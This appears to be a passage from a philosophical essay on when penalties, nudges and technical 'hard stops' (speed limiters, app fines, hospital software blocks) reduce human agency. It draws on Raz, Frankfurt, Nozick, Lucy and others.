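Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) focuses less on who makes a threat than on what options a person has left. It argues that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of options, suitable mental abilities, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. Raz imagined a man who has fallen into a pit and will spend the rest of his life there. He has enough food and can choose when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. Raz also imagined a woman alone on an island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her. Her decisions are all important, but staying alive leaves her no time or energy for anything else.

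Neither the man in the pit nor the hunted woman has an adequate range of options, although both make choices all day. A picker who can choose only which hand to scan with is a little like the man in the pit. A rider who will lose her account if she refuses once more is more like the hunted woman, because she has to think about staying on the platform each time her phone buzzes.

Serena Olsaretti (discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) distinguishes freedom from voluntariness. People's freedom depends on what they can do. A choice is voluntary unless a person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. A rider with a second job may voluntarily accept a delivery that another rider accepts only because she has no other way to pay her rent, even though the app shows both riders the same fee and penalty.

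This explains why a penalty can matter so much while leaving refusal possible. It also undermines the idea that even the smallest penalty ends agency. A trivial penalty leaves people with acceptable alternatives, and the amount at which it stops doing so varies from person to person. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall doubts that the right test is whether the options are adequate, and argues for asking which range of options would be best.

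### Rules that a driver can break

The boundary between cases where people can refuse and cases where they can't looks more promising because it doesn't depend on a baseline, a speaker's motives or anybody's savings. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword uses the term "technological management" for designing products, places or processes so that people can't do things a rule might otherwise have forbidden. Fences and safes are old examples. The term also covers removing people from an activity by automating it.

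Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, compares a legal speed limit with a limiter that stops a car from exceeding it. To control speed by law, officials set a limit, publicise it, announce penalties and enforce them. This depends on drivers being able to understand a rule, think about it and adjust what they do. A limiter doesn't depend on any of these abilities and would work just as well on a driver who didn't know the limit. Lucy considers this a difference of kind rather than degree, because drivers can always break the law, whereas the limiter makes their decision about whether to comply redundant.

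When people can break a rule, they also have a way to challenge it. A driver who speeds to hospital can explain herself to a court, and the court may decide that the rule should have an exception. If a speed limiter holds her to the limit, she arrives late, and no court hears the case because nobody broke the law.

A speed limiter takes away more than the chance to do wrong, because it stops reckless drivers and also a driver speeding up to avoid a swerving lorry. It therefore matters less for speed limiters whether bad options contribute to the value of autonomy. Raz thought they add nothing, so on his view people lose little when they can no longer drive recklessly. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* concludes that he went too far, and Wall argues that some people may need access to immoral options to have an adequate range of options.

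Lucy also considers whether people might use the freed time and attention to make better choices. He thinks this unlikely, because the companies that develop such technology have shown little respect for their users' agency. That worry is reasonable for a delivery platform, but weaker for a city that fits limiters to its own lorries.

### Counting what a penalty removes

Lucy's method for measuring the loss comes from the philosophers Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter, who apply it to freedom. Write *A* for the number of actions open to somebody and *U* for the number that other people have made unavailable. Then

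overall freedom = *A* / (*A* + *U*).

In Lucy's example, one person can walk down a street, enter a neighbour's premises and drink her orange juice, and walk away. A second person can walk down the street and walk away, but a geofence (an electronic boundary) keeps him out of the premises, so he can't drink the juice. The first person scores 3/3, or 1, and the second scores 2/3.

This seems to put the whole loss at prevention, since a trespasser who only faces a fine can still drink the juice. But Carter and Steiner also ask which actions people can do together, and penalties remove combinations. Suppose a rider has 150 euros, the exact cost of repairing her bicycle, and receives an unwelcome order:

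- **Without a penalty**, she can accept or decline, and either way she can repair the bicycle or leave it. That gives four combinations.
- **With a penalty of 150 euros for declining**, she can no longer decline and pay for the repair. Three combinations remain.
- **If the app prevents her from declining**, she can only accept, with or without the repair. Two remain.

Prevention removes more choice than the penalty does, but the penalty also removes some, just as the threat of suspension reduced a driver's empowerment over two journeys. Lucy's counting method therefore shows only a difference of degree, which is a weaker conclusion than the difference in kind he argues for.

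Whether an action is impossible also depends on how one describes it. A doctor facing a complete block can't order the drug through the hospital's software, but she may be able to get it for the patient by sending him to another hospital. The boundary between possible and impossible is sharp only after somebody has specified the action, the system and the time available.

### People who would have done the same anyway

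In the seventeenth century, John Locke described a man whom others carry into a locked room while he sleeps. The man wakes beside someone he has longed to see and gladly stays. Locke thought he stays voluntarily, even though he isn't free to leave.

Frankfurt made a stronger case in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). He argued against the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In his story, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and can make him do it, but would rather not intervene. Black waits, and will step in only if Jones is about to decide against the action. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing.

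Jones couldn't have avoided the action, but Black played no part in it. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black. If he is right, having no alternative doesn't by itself prevent people from acting for their own reasons.

Critics have asked how Black can know what Jones will decide. If an earlier sign guarantees the decision, the story assumes that Jones's choices are already fixed, which is part of what the two sides dispute. If the sign is unreliable, Jones might still decide differently. A speed limiter avoids this problem because it doesn't need to predict anyone's decisions. A driver can decide to speed and press the pedal, but the car won't exceed the limit.

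A driver who keeps to 30 because there is a school nearby acts for her own reasons, even if a limiter stops her car from going faster. The driver behind her may have the same limiter and be pressing the pedal to the floor. Under Frankfurt's replacement principle, people aren't responsible for something they did only because they couldn't have done otherwise. That applies to the second driver but not the first, although both cars record a steady 30.

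A threat can come close to prevention in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a bouncer who tells a customer to leave and could carry her out if she refused. She walks out, but she would have ended up outside whatever she decided. Unlike Jones, she acts because she has no alternative.

Frankfurt's argument refutes the claim that agency always disappears when refusal becomes impossible, but people can still lose part of it. Agency, as defined here, includes choosing between real options as well as acting for one's own reasons. Jones acts for his own reasons but has no real options to choose between. If he had changed his mind, he would have discovered that Black had removed the alternative, just as the driver outside the school would when the lorry swerved.

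### One more euro

Suppose an app fines riders for declining an order. If the fine is zero, a rider is free to decline. Raising the fine by one euro never seems to turn a free choice into a forced one. If it never does, she is still free to decline when the fine is 1 euro, then 2 euros, and so on up to 10,000 euros.

This is a version of the sorites paradox. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so it appears that no amount of sand is a heap.

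The argument also works backwards. A fine of 10,000 euros forces a rider who earns 15 euros an hour to accept. Taking off one euro never seems to free her, so a fine of zero forces her too. The two conclusions contradict each other, so something must be wrong with the claim that a single euro never matters.

In *The Tale of the Slave*, Nozick uses a series like the backward one to make a political argument. It starts with a slave at the mercy of a brutal master. The master then beats him only for breaking rules, later treats his slaves according to need and merit, and later still requires only three days' work a week. By the end, thousands of people govern the former slave by voting, and he has a vote too. Nozick asks which change ended the slavery. Being unable to name one doesn't show that the slavery never ended, just as being unable to name the exact euro at which a fine becomes unbearable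 doesn't show that every fine is bearable.

The fine at which a particular rider stops refusing is easier to find. If declining is worth 37.50 euros to her and the fine is certain, she declines when the fine is 37 euros and accepts when it is 38. But her freedom doesn't change much between those two amounts. She decides that declining isn't worth 38 euros, just as she might decide that a shirt isn't worth its price.

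Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the sorites argument. Some think there is an exact boundary that nobody can know. Others think a statement such as "she is free to decline" can be partly true, and that each euro added to the fine makes it slightly less true. Under either view, a rider facing no fine clearly has a free choice and one facing a fine of 10,000 euros clearly doesn't.

Lawmakers often set an exact limit, such as a voting age of 18, even though judgement develops gradually, because officials need a rule they can apply. The European court in the SCHUFA case chose a vaguer test when it treated a score that lenders follow "in almost all cases" as a decision. Later courts will have to settle how many exceptions lenders must make before a score no longer counts as a decision.

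A fine never makes an action impossible, however large it is, because someone with enough at stake can still choose to incur it. Physical resistance can make an action impossible. If engineers stiffen a pedal one newton at a time, the driver eventually can't press it. That point comes earlier for a frail driver than for a strong one, and earlier for both when they are tired. The boundary between difficult and impossible is therefore blurred for a pedal, but exact for an engine that delivers no more power.

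Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that when armed forces use AI, agency arises from people and machines working together. She places their working practices on a spectrum from more human agency to more machine agency. This fits an officer who can check a list of suggested targets with more or less care. But a spectrum can still contain sudden drops. An officer who has ten seconds to veto an attack loses most of her influence over it when that time runs out.

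### Four designs compared

The table applies each proposed boundary to four designs.

| Design | Advice or order? | Is refusal penalised? | Is refusal possible? | If agency only fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Advice | No | Yes | A clear case of keeping the choice |
| Soft stop with a written reason | Advice, with a request to think again | Not formally, though colleagues may disapprove | Yes | Close to advice if typing takes seconds |
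| Reporting with a penalty | An order if the employer presents it as binding, otherwise a price | Yes | Yes | Depends on the penalty and the person's means |
| Hard stop | Neither, since it works without anyone obeying | There is no refusal to penalise | No | A clear case of losing that option |

The first two tests don't handle hard stops well. A hospital may have ordered doctors not to combine two drugs, but a hard stop also prevents a doctor who has never heard of the order from combining them. Nozick's account of coercion covers threats but not direct force, so a hard stop isn't coercion as he defines it. Someone who used his test to measure lost choice would have to say that a hard stop leaves people more choice than the threat of a 10-euro fine. Other philosophers avoid this result by counting force as a kind of coercion.

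The only reasonably sharp boundary that concerns what the person can do is the point where refusing becomes impossible. But this puts a driver who hears a short beep on the same side as a rider who would lose her livelihood by refusing. For most practical purposes, the rider is closer to someone facing a hard stop, even though she could still refuse if the staircase were on fire. The boundary marks the loss of a particular option, and people can lose much of their agency before they reach it.

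### Choices about later choices

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begs for release. Once the singing starts he has no choice, but he arranged this himself and would have regretted staying free.

A person can therefore have control over a machine at several levels: whether to accept it, what to do each time it intervenes, and whether to get rid of it. Suppose three drivers have identical speed limiters. One can have hers removed any Saturday, one has signed a contract to keep hers for a year, and one must keep hers or lose her licence. None of them can speed this afternoon, but the first has given up very little, because she could be driving without it by next week.

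Lucy's distinction between agency and autonomy helps explain why someone might want a speed limiter. He draws on Frankfurt's idea that people can have desires about their own desires, such as wanting not to be tempted to speed. Autonomy, in this sense, is the ability to judge temptations and decide which to act on. A limiter reduces what its owner can do on the road, but it can also hold her to a decision she made with more thought than she gives to any single journey.

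Consent at the start is less reassuring when somebody has removed the alternatives. Zimmerman imagines an employer who offers a destitute man on an island work for barely enough to live on. If the employer merely found him there, the wage improves his position. But if the employer keeps him there by preventing anyone from building boats, Zimmerman considers the offer coercive, because the man could otherwise have left for something better. By the same reasoning, a state that makes suspensions harsher so that drivers will accept limiters acts a little like that employer.

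People can also have plenty of choice within an arrangement they can't leave. Suppose a platform sells a rider her bicycle on credit and takes the payments out of her delivery earnings. The app only suggests orders, and she can decline any of them without being reported or penalized. If she quits, the whole debt falls due, and she can't pay it. Each suggestion is advice, but over the month she has to accept enough of them to cover her payments.

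How much choice people keep also depends on who can change the terms. The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with their choices at will, even if that person rarely does. A speed assistance system that now only warns drivers might need just a software update to prevent speeding. If the manufacturer can install that update without asking, the driver can ignore the warnings for now but has no say in whether she will still be able to later.
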